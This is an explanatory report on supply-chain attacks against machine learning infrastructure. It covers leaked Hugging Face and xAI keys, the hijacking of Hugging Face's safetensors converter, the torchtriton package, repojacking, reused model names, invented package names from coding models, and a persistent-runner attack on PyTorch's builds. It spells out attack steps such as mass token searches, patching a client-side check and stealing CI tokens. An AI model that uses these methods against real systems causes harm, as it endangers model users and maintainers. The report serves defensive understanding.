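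The .ckpt files were more likely made for the machine learning library PyTorch than for TensorFlow, the library Wiz names. The MIT group's training library, robustness, is built on PyTorch and has a function for restoring a model from a checkpoint file. Wiz's warning still holds, because PyTorch checkpoints normally use pickle too.

With the leaked token, an intruder could have downloaded one of the models, added code to it and uploaded it again under the same name. The link in the repository would have stayed the same, and GitHub's history would not have shown a change because the weights were stored outside Git.

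An altered file would have infected only people who downloaded it after the change and then loaded it, so Wiz overstates the risk when it writes that every user who trusted Microsoft's repository would have been infected. Still, these people would have been following the official instructions of a well-known laboratory.

The same kind of token can put ordinary software at risk. The security company Trend Micro later described overly permissive SAS tokens that could have let an attacker replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

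Pickle files are still common, although safer formats such as safetensors store the weights without executable instructions. In a survey of popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face, *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 repositories, or 9.3 per cent of those surveyed. Older models also keep the format in use. *PickleFuzzer* cites a study in which monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

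The download figure probably overstates how often people load pickle files. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that authors who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so some of those downloads may have been of the safer safetensors file. The robust image models moved to Hugging Face as .ckpt files and are still in that format.

### What the investigation found

Neither company reported that anyone had altered a model or that anyone besides Wiz had used the token. Microsoft concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, and it told customers they did not need to do anything. Wiz's report mostly describes what the token would have allowed, so both accounts can be right.

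Microsoft's response does not explain why its services were safe even though Wiz found passwords to them in the backups. The passwords may have stopped working when the two employees left. Microsoft also does not mention that the models could have been overwritten, or say whether it compared them with clean copies. Its assurances concern customers and internal services, but an altered model would have harmed outside researchers, who may not have been customers.

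Microsoft has not disclosed which records it had, so it is also unclear how far back it could look. By default, Azure keeps summary figures on a storage account's traffic for up to 93 days, and detailed logs exist only if someone has turned them on. Without those logs, Microsoft could have checked for unusual activity in the spring of 2023 but not in 2021 or 2022.

Wiz recommends a separate storage account for files meant for the public. A separate account would have kept the backups out of reach, but anyone with the same full-control token could still have replaced the models.

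## Leaked keys to model hubs and private models: Hugging Face and xAI, 2023 to 2025

Microsoft's storage link opened a single account. A token for a model hub can expose more, because it usually has the same access as the person who created it, including access to that person's organisations. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token can download every repository its owner can read, public or private. A write token can also change every repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token works only on the resources its owner selects. If a student who belongs to three research groups creates a write token to upload one model, that token may be able to replace the models of all three groups.

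### How Lasso found and tested tokens

In November 2023, Lasso Security, which sells protection for language models, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for leaked Hugging Face tokens. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that the company found 1,681 valid tokens.

Hugging Face tokens issued to users are easy to recognise because they begin with "hf_". Lasso could search GitHub for the full token pattern, but GitHub showed only the first 100 results, and one search had about 2,400. Lasso got around the limit by adding two letters to the prefix and running a separate search for each pair. There are at least 676 pairs (26 × 26, ignoring capitals), so 2,400 results would average fewer than four per search.

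Hugging Face's own search did not accept patterns, and it returned some inexact matches. For example, a search for "hf_aa" also found strings with only one "a" in the right place, so Lasso adjusted its searches and ran them again.

Lasso then tested each token with "whoami", a Hugging Face function that identifies a token's owner. The reply included the owner's name and email address, the token's permissions, and the owner's organisations and role in each. Lasso used this information to list the models and datasets each token could reach and to write to the owners. A thief could use the same replies to find the most valuable tokens.

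### Write access to Llama, BLOOM and Pythia

The tokens gave Lasso access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. This number is a poor measure of the danger because it includes organisations where the token's owner could only read files. Lasso counted 655 users' tokens with write permission, 39 per cent of the total, and 77 of these could write to an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributes the 655 tokens to organisations, but SecurityWeek quotes Lasso's original wording, which refers to users.

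The 77 tokens were the most dangerous. They included tokens with write access to three organisations whose language models had millions of downloads:

- Meta's Llama organisation, which hosted Llama 2
- BigScience Workshop, the research collaboration that made BLOOM
- EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia

To check its access, Lasso created a model repository called "test" in Meta's organisation, and it appeared in Hugging Face's search. Lasso did not report replacing any real model. Creating a repository is slightly weaker evidence of full access than changing an existing one, since some members of a Hugging Face organisation can create repositories but edit only their own. However, the "whoami" replies listed each owner's permissions, and Lanyado describes the access to all three organisations as full read and write, so an intruder could probably have replaced the existing models.

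Lasso could also write to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Someone who alters a dataset can affect the models that other groups later train on it, an attack known as data poisoning. A safer file format does not prevent this, because the harm comes from the training examples.

The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models and over 2,500 datasets associated with them. Lanyado writes that Lasso was able to "steal" these models. Lanyado's quotation marks suggest that the figure is the number Lasso could have downloaded. The report gives one example, a private model from Microsoft.

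Lasso reported no misuse by anyone else, but its method could not have detected any, because "whoami" shows a token's permissions but does not show who has used it.

### Retired tokens that could still read

Lasso downloaded the Microsoft model with an organisation token, which belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had already announced that it was retiring these tokens, and its Python library did not accept them for login.

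But that refusal came from the library's login function, which checked the type of token. The library runs on the user's computer, where the user can edit it. After a small change to the function, Lasso could use leaked organisation tokens to download private models, but uploads still failed. An organisation that had read the announcement might reasonably have thought that an old token in its public code was harmless.

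Hugging Face removed the tokens' read access after Lasso reported the problem, and told TechTarget that it had invalidated all the leaked tokens Lasso had found. Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and other organisations revoked their tokens the day they heard from Lasso.

The two companies disagreed about who was responsible. Hugging Face pointed out that users had posted the tokens themselves. Lanyado argued that the hub should continually scan for exposed tokens and revoke them or warn their owners, as GitHub already did for some of its own tokens. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) reports that by August 2024 the company scanned all repositories and emailed the owner of any secret that still worked. The secret could stay valid until the owner acted. Hugging Face now also lets anyone who finds a leaked hub token submit it for immediate revocation, even if they have no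 rights over the account.

### The bot that converted unsafe files

Hugging Face also ran a service that converted PyTorch models, which are often pickle files, to the safer safetensors format. Anyone could enter the name of a public model's repository, and the service would download and convert the model. An official account, SFconvertbot, then opened a pull request to add the new file, and the model's owner decided whether to accept it.

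In HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which the security company HiddenLayer published on 21 February 2024, the conversion itself turned out to be the weak point. The service had to load a pickle file in order to convert it, and it did not restrict what the file could run. HiddenLayer tested this in stages:

1. It hid a harmless command in AlexNet, an image recognition model, and gave the model to its own copy of the converter. The command ran.
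2. The converter then rejected the model, because the hidden code had changed the file's size by more than 1 per cent.
3. HiddenLayer rewrote the hidden code to disable the size check while the converter was running.
4. It submitted the new model to Hugging Face's live service, and the bot opened a pull request as usual.
5. It used a malicious model to make the live service contact an outside address, which showed that an intruder could send data out.

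The service's code showed that the bot's token was in an environment variable, where the hidden command could have read it. HiddenLayer did not take the token.

An intruder with the token could have opened pull requests under the bot's name. Any Hugging Face user can open a pull request on a public model, so the main gain would have been the bot's established reputation. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and it was the only user whose pull request had been accepted on one Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in a month. Model owners also cannot check new weights by reading them, as they might a code change.

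HiddenLayer also argued, on weaker evidence, that an intruder could have stayed inside the service and altered every model that people converted afterwards. It tested the idea on its own imitation of the converter, where a function it had replaced stayed replaced after the page was refreshed. The live service used the same software and may well have behaved the same way, but HiddenLayer stopped before trying it there. If the live service did behave this way, people who supplied a token to convert a private model could have had that token stolen too.

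HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model. It said someone might already have abused the service, but its download figures show only how many people such an attack might have reached.

Hugging Face had been warned about the same weakness almost a year earlier. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, described how a malicious model could run code on the hub during conversion. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face was running the conversion script on its servers, so they left the severity undetermined. They recommended adding a warning in the short term and either restricting how the script loads models or removing it in the long term.

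Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April 2023 Trail of Bits listed the problem as resolved. The warning could help someone who ran the script by hand, but it did not protect the hosted service, which loaded files that strangers had chosen.

By March 2026, Hugging Face had switched the converter to the restricted mode, which blocks the kind of command HiddenLayer used. The script's warning still advises people to use the hosted service, among other options, for files they do not trust. Using the service protects their own computers but sends it the riskiest files.

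### Secrets stored in Spaces

In late May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform. It suspected that an intruder had read some of the secrets that developers had stored in their apps' settings, where the hub advises them to keep secrets. It disclosed this on 31 May in *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024).

Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that were among the secrets and emailed their owners. It could not revoke every key, because apps also store keys for outside services, such as cloud storage or a commercial model. It therefore advised users to replace any key or token they had stored.

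The company made several other changes:

- It removed organisation tokens completely, which made it easier to trace an action to a person.
- It began using a key management service, a separate system for handling encryption keys, to protect Spaces secrets.
- It improved its detection of leaked tokens and its ability to invalidate them.
- It recommended fine-grained tokens, which had become the default.

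Hugging Face also planned to retire ordinary read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older types did. More than two years later, in August 2026, its documentation still listed read and write tokens.

Hugging Face did not give a cause or the number of affected apps in its notice, and TechTarget headlined its report *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. Hugging Face did not report any use of stolen secrets, but it was still investigating with outside specialists. It again advised users to replace their tokens after a separate intrusion, which it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

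### Token files on shared university computers

A token can also leak on the computer where its owner uses it. Many researchers download and upload models with huggingface_hub, Hugging Face's Python library, which saves the user's token in a file in their home directory. On most systems, the library had left this file readable by every user of the machine, according to the release notes for a May 2026 version (*pypi huggingface-hub 1.16.0*).

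Linux and macOS represent a file's permissions with three digits, one each for its owner, its group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for read access and 2 for write access, where granted. The library had used Python's default permissions, which commonly produce those in the first row below. The new version sets those in the second row.

| Setting | Owner | Group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
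| 644 | Read and write | Read | Read |
| 600 | Read and write | No access | No access |

The new version also restricts access to the folder that contains the file. Command-line tools from GitHub, Amazon and Google already protected their saved credentials this way.

The old setting did little harm on a laptop with one user. On a university cluster, hundreds of students and researchers may have accounts on the same machines, and their home directories are often on a disk that all the machines share. Another local user who can get into the home directory can copy the token and act as its owner on the hub. Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2026) rates the weakness a medium risk and lists versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 as affected.

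Some administrators close home directories to other users, which blocks this attack. Others leave them open so that colleagues can share code and data. If one student on an open system installs a malicious package, it could collect other users' tokens, so the thief need not be a colleague.

The new version corrects the file's permissions only when it next saves a token, so a token saved before the upgrade stays readable by others until its owner logs in again or changes the permissions by hand. If other people could have read the file, the owner should also replace the token, since most systems don't record who has read a file. Neither the release notes nor Aikido reports a theft.

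### The xAI keys

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its Grok models on its own servers, and programs send them prompts through an API. In early 2025, a member of its technical staff published an API key in a GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the leak on 1 May.

GitGuardian's scanner had detected the key and alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the problem through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity does not report when the key itself was revoked.

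The key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model is one that its developer has trained further for a particular purpose. The list included:

| Model | GitGuardian's description |
|---|---|
| grok-2.5V | Apparently unreleased |
| research-grok-2p5v-1018 | In development |
| tweet-rejector | Private |
| grok-spacex-2024-11-04 | Private |

GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla. A name such as grok-spacex makes this seem likely, but does not show what data the model was trained on. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, saw no indication that the key gave access to user data or federal government data. He warned that the models might still reveal details of internal projects in their answers.

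GitGuardian showed that the key gave access to the API under the employee's identity, which would let a stranger send prompts. Another GitGuardian executive suggested that an attacker might use such access to alter a model or put code into the supply chain, but GitGuardian did not show that the key could be used to change a model's weights or xAI's software.

A second leak followed on 13 July 2025. An employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), who had previously worked for several of Musk's companies, uploaded a script called agent.py that contained an xAI key. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key worked with at least 52 models, including grok-4-0709, which xAI had created four days earlier. It is unclear how many of the 52 were private.

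GitGuardian flagged the key, and the repository disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed the employee. But the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report on 14 July.

KrebsOnSecurity's May article identified the person behind the first leak as an xAI employee, but its July article describes that person as another DOGE employee. The July description may be a mistake, or the person may have worked for both.

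### Writing, reading and querying

The leaked keys in these cases allowed three kinds of access, which Hugging Face now separates when a user creates a token. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists Read-Only, Inference (running a model to get answers) and Write among the ready-made options.

| Access | Example | What it permits | Misuse reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a weights repository | Llama, BLOOM and Pythia, 2023 | Replacing a model that other people download | None |
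| Reading private weights | Microsoft's private model, 2023 | Copying the model and running it elsewhere | None, apart from Lasso's test download |
| Querying a private model | xAI, 2025 | Sending prompts and collecting answers | None |

Write access endangers the most people, because an altered model can harm everyone who downloads it. The hub records each change as a commit in the repository's history, so the owner can find the change and restore the old file, but people who have already downloaded the altered one keep their copies. Ordinary write tokens also allow reading, so a thief could copy the owner's private models without changing anything.

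Someone who downloads private weights mainly harms the model's owner. Revoking the token stops further downloads, but the thief keeps any existing copy and can run it without limits, study it or train it to ignore its safety rules. Such a theft is also harder to notice than a changed file. In 2024, Hugging Face offered audit logs only to enterprise customers, and its description of them mentioned changes to repositories, settings and billing, but not downloads.

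A thief who can only query a model gains much less, because the weights stay on the company's servers and access ends when the company revokes the key. Before then, the thief can run up charges, test unreleased models and look for private training data in their answers. With enough queries, the thief could also train an imitation model on the answers.

xAI could have looked for strangers' requests in its usage records, if it kept them. In May, neither the company nor the employee whose key had leaked responded to KrebsOnSecurity's requests for comment.

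## Names that fetched the wrong code: torchtriton, submodules and abandoned accounts

PyTorch publishes a nightly test build for people who want new features early. Linux users who installed one of these builds with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received malware. The attacker had registered a package name on PyPI that PyTorch used but did not own there, which required no leaked token or access to PyTorch's build machines.

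### How the wrong torchtriton reached users

The name was torchtriton. PyTorch's own package of that name contained Triton, a tool for writing fast code for graphics processors, and PyTorch distributed it through a separate index for nightly builds. The attack, as PyTorch describes it in its notice to users, worked like this:

1. The attacker uploaded a different package called torchtriton to PyPI.
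2. A user asked pip for the nightly build, and pip searched PyTorch's index as well as PyPI.
3. pip found the build on PyTorch's index and read its list of dependencies, which included torchtriton.
4. pip found a torchtriton on each index and installed the one from PyPI.
5. The malicious program inside the package ran when some code imported Triton.

PyTorch explains the fourth step by a rule that PyPI "takes precedence". But pip chooses the higher version number, so the attacker probably gave the package a higher number than PyTorch's. Either way, the users had typed every name correctly and had never asked for torchtriton.

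This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. Birsan had already publicised it in 2021, and *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) credits him with demonstrating it against both pip and npm. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

### What the malware collected

The program collected basic facts about the machine, such as its name and the current user, and then took data that could give access to other systems.

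| What it took | What this can contain on a research machine |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys for model hubs, cloud storage and experiment trackers |
| Files in the .ssh folder | Private keys for logging in to clusters and GitHub |
| The first 1,000 files in the home directory | Scripts, notebooks and settings |
| .gitconfig | The user's name, email address and Git settings |
| /etc/passwd and /etc/hosts | The machine's account names and the addresses of nearby machines |

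The program also took keys from researchers who had followed the usual advice and kept them in environment variables, outside the code. It uploaded files only if they were smaller than 99,999 bytes, which excluded model weights and large datasets but almost no keys or scripts.

The data left the machine as encrypted DNS queries. DNS turns a site's name into a numerical address, and many networks allow DNS queries even where they block other traffic.

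The malware ran only when Triton was imported, and PyTorch does not import it by default, so some people who installed the package never ran the malware. But a post in PyTorch's forum thread on the attack, *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, calls TorchDynamo an important reason for trying the nightly builds. TorchDynamo is part of PyTorch's compiler, which uses Triton to produce code for graphics processors. The people most interested in the new version were therefore probably also the most likely to trigger the malware.

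PyTorch's notice gives no download count, so the number of victims is unknown.

The package's creator later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the collected data, according to an incident record by Wiz (2022). Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, and a harmless demonstration would not have needed private keys, since a machine's name is enough to prove that code ran there. So anyone who had imported the package still had good reason to replace every key on the machine.

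### How PyTorch responded

PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December. It removed the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton from its index and told users to uninstall them. Users also had to clear pip's cache of earlier downloads, from which pip might otherwise have reinstalled the malicious file. PyTorch published a command to check for the file, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the name.

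PyTorch then renamed its dependency to pytorch-triton and registered an empty package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. This protects only that name, and a user in the forum thread asked whether PyTorch would automatically check for other dependencies whose names were still free on PyPI. Such a check would have dealt with the wider problem.

### Submodules and addresses that change hands

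Submodules have a similar weakness, because Git fetches them from an address that can pass to a new owner.

Suppose a project includes a submodule from an account called "oldlab". The lab renames its account, and a stranger registers "oldlab", uploads a copy of the original repository with its full history, and adds a malicious commit. People who clone the project still get the right files, because the stranger's copy contains the commit the project recorded. When a maintainer later updates the submodule to its newest version, the project records the malicious commit instead, and everyone who clones the project afterwards receives it.

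Git has also had flaws of its own in how it handles submodules. One of them, CVE-2025-48384, became public in July 2025 and let a malicious repository run code on the machine of anyone who cloned it together with its submodules. It affected macOS and Linux. The finder's account, dgl.cx's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025), traces it to the carriage return, an invisible character that some systems put at the end of a line:

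1. The attacker's .gitmodules file gives a folder for the submodule, and the folder's name ends in a carriage return. Git reads the full name and accepts it as safe.
2. Git copies the name into a second settings file, but without quotation marks.
3. When Git reads the second file, it takes the carriage return for part of the line ending and drops it. The name now refers to a different folder, which Git has not checked.
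4. The attacker has put a link in that place, leading to the folder where Git keeps hooks, which are scripts that it runs automatically. The submodule's files land there, and Git runs one of them.

The recorded commit doesn't protect users here, because the attacker wrote the whole repository and chose the commit. Updating Git fixes the vulnerability. Users can also clone without the submodules and read .gitmodules before fetching them. GitHub Desktop, a graphical Git client, fetched submodules by default, so its users had no chance to read the file first.

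CrowdStrike's *Falcon Defends Against Git Vulnerability CVE-2025-48384* describes a campaign in which attackers exploited the flaw by persuading people to clone a malicious repository. A hook from one of its submodules started the malware and then deleted the submodule's files. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records that on 25 August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, does not give the number of victims or their line of work.

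There appears to be no documented case of a malicious submodule in a machine learning repository. The only evidence of risk is that submodules have been a real danger in other software and that research projects use them in the same way.

### Renamed GitHub accounts

The "oldlab" example depends on how GitHub treats renamed accounts. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so existing links and scripts keep working, but it also lets others register the old name. If someone does, and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the old links lead to that person's files. Security researchers call this repojacking.

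The largest count comes from Aqua Security's *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking*, published in 2023. Aqua took the names of 125 million repositories from public activity logs for June 2019 and sampled 1 per cent of them. Of that sample, 36,983 (2.95 per cent) still redirected even though the old account name was available.

Aqua then applied the rate to GitHub's roughly 300 million repositories and concluded that millions might be vulnerable. The estimate is probably too high, because owners of names from 2019 had had four years to rename or sell them, while many repositories were much newer. Aqua also counted every free name, whether or not anyone still used the old address, and disregarded GitHub's own protection because others had bypassed it.

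In one of Aqua's examples, an installation script in a repository belonging to Lyft, the taxi company, downloaded and ran a file from an account called YesGraph, a name Aqua was able to register. In another, the instructions in a Google repository included a step to clone a project from "socraticorg", the former account of a company Google had bought. Google corrected the instructions, and Lyft, which said its repository was not in use, retired it within two days. Aqua also placed harmless test code at several abandoned addresses and recorded it running on machines connected to some big companies.

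The Google case is the closest to research code, where instructions often tell readers to clone another group's repository by hand.

GitHub permanently retires a repository's old name only if people cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before the rename. Many repositories that accompany a single paper would not meet that threshold, and a repository that becomes popular after the rename gets no protection either. The security company Checkmarx found a way to bypass the rule by creating a repository and renaming an account at almost the same moment. This left more than 4,000 packages open to takeover until GitHub fixed the flaw.

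### Dead links in papers

Papers are likely to contain old addresses because authors rarely correct a link after publication. No study appears to have counted how many links in machine learning papers a stranger could take over. The closest figures are for dead links in software engineering papers, and they vary considerably.

*Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) checked links to code and data in papers from 2017 to 2022 and found 9.4 per cent of them dead. The share was 29.8 per cent for 2017 and 4.8 per cent for 2022. Of the links to GitHub, 6.4 per cent were dead, compared with 11.8 per cent of links to personal homepages. A smaller study, *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023), found that only 4 of 342 repositories belonging to papers had disappeared.

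These numbers are a poor substitute for the missing figure and could be too high or too low. Many dead links are harmless, because an author who deletes a repository but keeps the account still controls the address. But a link to a renamed account redirects to the right place and would pass a link checker, even though anyone could register the old name. Personal homepages carry a separate risk, because someone else can buy the domain if it expires.

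The reach of a reclaimed address depends on how many projects build on the code there. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted the acknowledgements of earlier repositories in code released with papers at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. The most acknowledged fifth of those earlier repositories received 81.5 per cent of all acknowledgements. This shows how concentrated reuse is, but it is little guide to how many machines an attacker could reach, because an acknowledgement usually means that code was copied or adapted, not that the project downloads it afresh each time. The most heavily used repositories are also the most likely to meet GitHub's threshold for protection.

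### Reused model names on Hugging Face

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model under the old model's name. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The consequences depend on what the original owner did before deleting the account.

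| | Owner deleted the account and its models | Owner moved the model, then deleted the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Downloads fail | Hugging Face redirects to the model's new home |
| After the takeover | Downloads work again, with the attacker's file | The redirect stops, and users get the attacker's file |
| Warning for users | A period of errors | None |

The second situation is worse. A company might buy another, move its models across and close the old account without doing anything wrong. Every script that uses the old name would keep running until a stranger claimed that name.

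Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial services that offer Hugging Face models. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and it marked each model as verified by Google to run there. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the hidden code after each test.

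Google's mark was accurate when Google awarded it, but it applied to a name, and the file under that name later changed. Since the researchers' report in February 2025, Google has scanned its list daily and blocked models whose owners have abandoned their accounts.

A search of GitHub then found thousands of repositories that mentioned reusable model names, some of them well known. Some mentions were in example notebooks and documentation rather than working code, so not every one would lead to a download. Saraf and Balassiano do not give an exact count or report that any attacker had used the method. A script that specifies a particular commit of a model avoids the problem, but many research scripts give only the name.

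Demonstration apps on Hugging Face have a related flaw in their web addresses. Gu and colleagues found that the hub forms an app's address by joining the account name and the app name with a hyphen, although account names can also contain hyphens. An app called "app-name" from the account "user" and an app called "name" from the account "user-app" would both get the address "user-app-name". If the first owner deletes the app, somebody with a different account can take over its address, and any outside website that displays the app will then show the new owner's page.

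### Package names that coding models invent

Language models that write code sometimes generate instructions to install a package that does not exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the nonexistent names and register them on PyPI. This practice is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The term became popular in April 2025.

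In the newest measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026, half about Python and half about JavaScript. He extracted the package names from the answers and, in November, checked the doubtful ones against PyPI and npm. He counted a name as invented only if no such package had existed when the model gave its answer.

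| Model | Invented share of Python package mentions | Invented share of all package mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 5.02% |

Between 3.85 and 5.88 per cent of the Python replies contained at least one invented name.

The questions came from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which found average rates of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The leading open model has since caught up with the commercial models, which have hardly improved. The real change may be smaller or larger than measured, because the newer models may have been trained on the old questions and the two studies filtered names slightly differently.

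Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62 to 6.10 per cent, partly because they counted some correct code as an error. Python users install PyYAML, for example, but write "import yaml", so a checker that looks for a package called "yaml" may wrongly flag the name as invented by the model. Removing such cases and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

An attacker gains most from made-up names that models generate repeatedly. All five models generated the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders can't register some of those names. PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

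Churilov also checked whether anyone was registering invented names. His list had become public by mistake on 30 April, so he could compare published names with unpublished ones. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered by early November, about 1 per cent, and publication made no visible difference. The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a rise to about 10 per cent. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to keep attackers from using them.

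The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. npm now holds 13 of them, so an attacker can't simply register them again.

The risk to researchers is therefore real but hard to estimate. The models Churilov tested were no longer the newest when the paper's latest version appeared, and he did not test coding agents that can look up a package before installing it. Such a lookup helps only if nobody has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, half of the wrong names already belonged to packages on PyPI, mostly poor-quality lookalikes. Churilov's rates exclude such names because he counted only packages that did not exist.

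### The fake OpenAI repository

Lookalikes also appear on model hubs. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the repository's description page was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to clone the repository and run a script.

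The script, loader.py, first printed fake training output, as if it were loading a model. It then called a function that was named as if it checked the file's integrity, but that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored on that site, the attacker could change it without touching the repository, and someone reading the script would not have seen what it would do.

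On Windows, the command led to a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. A stolen browser session can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step. The attack failed silently on Linux and macOS, so it would have done nothing on most training clusters, which run Linux. But a researcher who tried the model on a Windows laptop could have had their SSH keys to the cluster stolen.

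The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both counts "almost certainly artificially inflated", though its evidence is stronger for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of the downloads. Even a genuine download did no harm unless the user ran one of the files on Windows, and the number who did is unknown.

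The inflated figures still helped the attacker, because they put the repository at the top of a list where people look for new models. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed the user anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with names borrowed from popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These repositories contained nearly the same script and fetched their command from the same address. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it, by which time the anthfu repositories had been online for almost two weeks.

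## Build systems open to outsiders: PyTorch and Ultralytics, 2023 to 2024

The torchtriton attacker did not reach PyTorch's build machines, but in August 2023, about eight months later, two security researchers reported that they had gained access to some of them and could alter PyTorch's releases. In December 2024, an attacker used a similar weakness to put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition.

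### How a stranger's code reaches a build machine

Many projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, which is free for public repositories. A project keeps files called workflows, which list commands and the event that starts them. A machine called a runner carries out the commands. Testing a pull request usually means running its code, so a stranger who opens one can often run their own code on the runner.

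The harm that program can do depends on the event and on who owns the runner.

| Event | Runner | What a stranger's code may reach |
|---|---|---|
| pull_request | GitHub's | A fresh virtual machine, which GitHub destroys after the job, and a read-only token |
| pull_request | The project's own | That machine, its network and possibly later jobs |
| pull_request_target | Either | The project's secrets, its build cache and a token that may be able to change the repository |

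For the ordinary pull_request event, GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposed change merged with the project's code. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) explains that an outsider can therefore rewrite the workflow and choose a different runner.

The pull_request_target event suits tasks that need more access, such as labelling or reformatting a contribution. GitHub runs the project's own copy of the workflow, so an outside contributor can't rewrite it. But the workflow starts without anyone's approval (The Hacker News, 2026) and has access to the project's secrets (GitHub, 2026).

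This is safe only if the workflow treats everything in the pull request as data. If it runs the contributed code or inserts a stranger's text into a command, the stranger gets the workflow's access. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), GitHub's documentation has warned about this danger since 2021.

### PyTorch's persistent machines

PyTorch can test much of its code only on specialised hardware such as graphics processors, and it had connected its own machines to its public repository, which GitHub advises against. By default, a pull request's workflows on GitHub need a maintainer's approval only if the author has never contributed to the project. John Stawinski and Adnan Khan became contributors by correcting a typo, then opened a draft pull request that ran their script on three of PyTorch's machines.

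Khan had used the same approach against GitHub itself in July 2023, when a one-character correction let him run code on machines that built the software images for GitHub's own runners. He kept his access to one machine for five days, and GitHub paid him $20,000 for the report.

The researchers' own job on PyTorch's machines carried no valuable secrets. Their program would have disappeared from one of GitHub's runners when the job ended, but PyTorch's machines kept running and took more jobs. The program could therefore stay in the background until a more trusted workflow arrived, then copy that workflow's token. The researchers used the token to start another workflow that held long-lived keys, and they ran their code inside it. They also deleted the logs of their earlier jobs.

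| Credential | What it opened | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary repository token | PyTorch's release pages on GitHub | Added Stawinski's name to the title of release 2.0.1 |
| Tokens of two bot accounts | More than 93 repositories, some of them private | Listed the repositories and permissions |
| Amazon cloud keys | Storage that contained PyTorch releases | Listed the files and confirmed that they could write |

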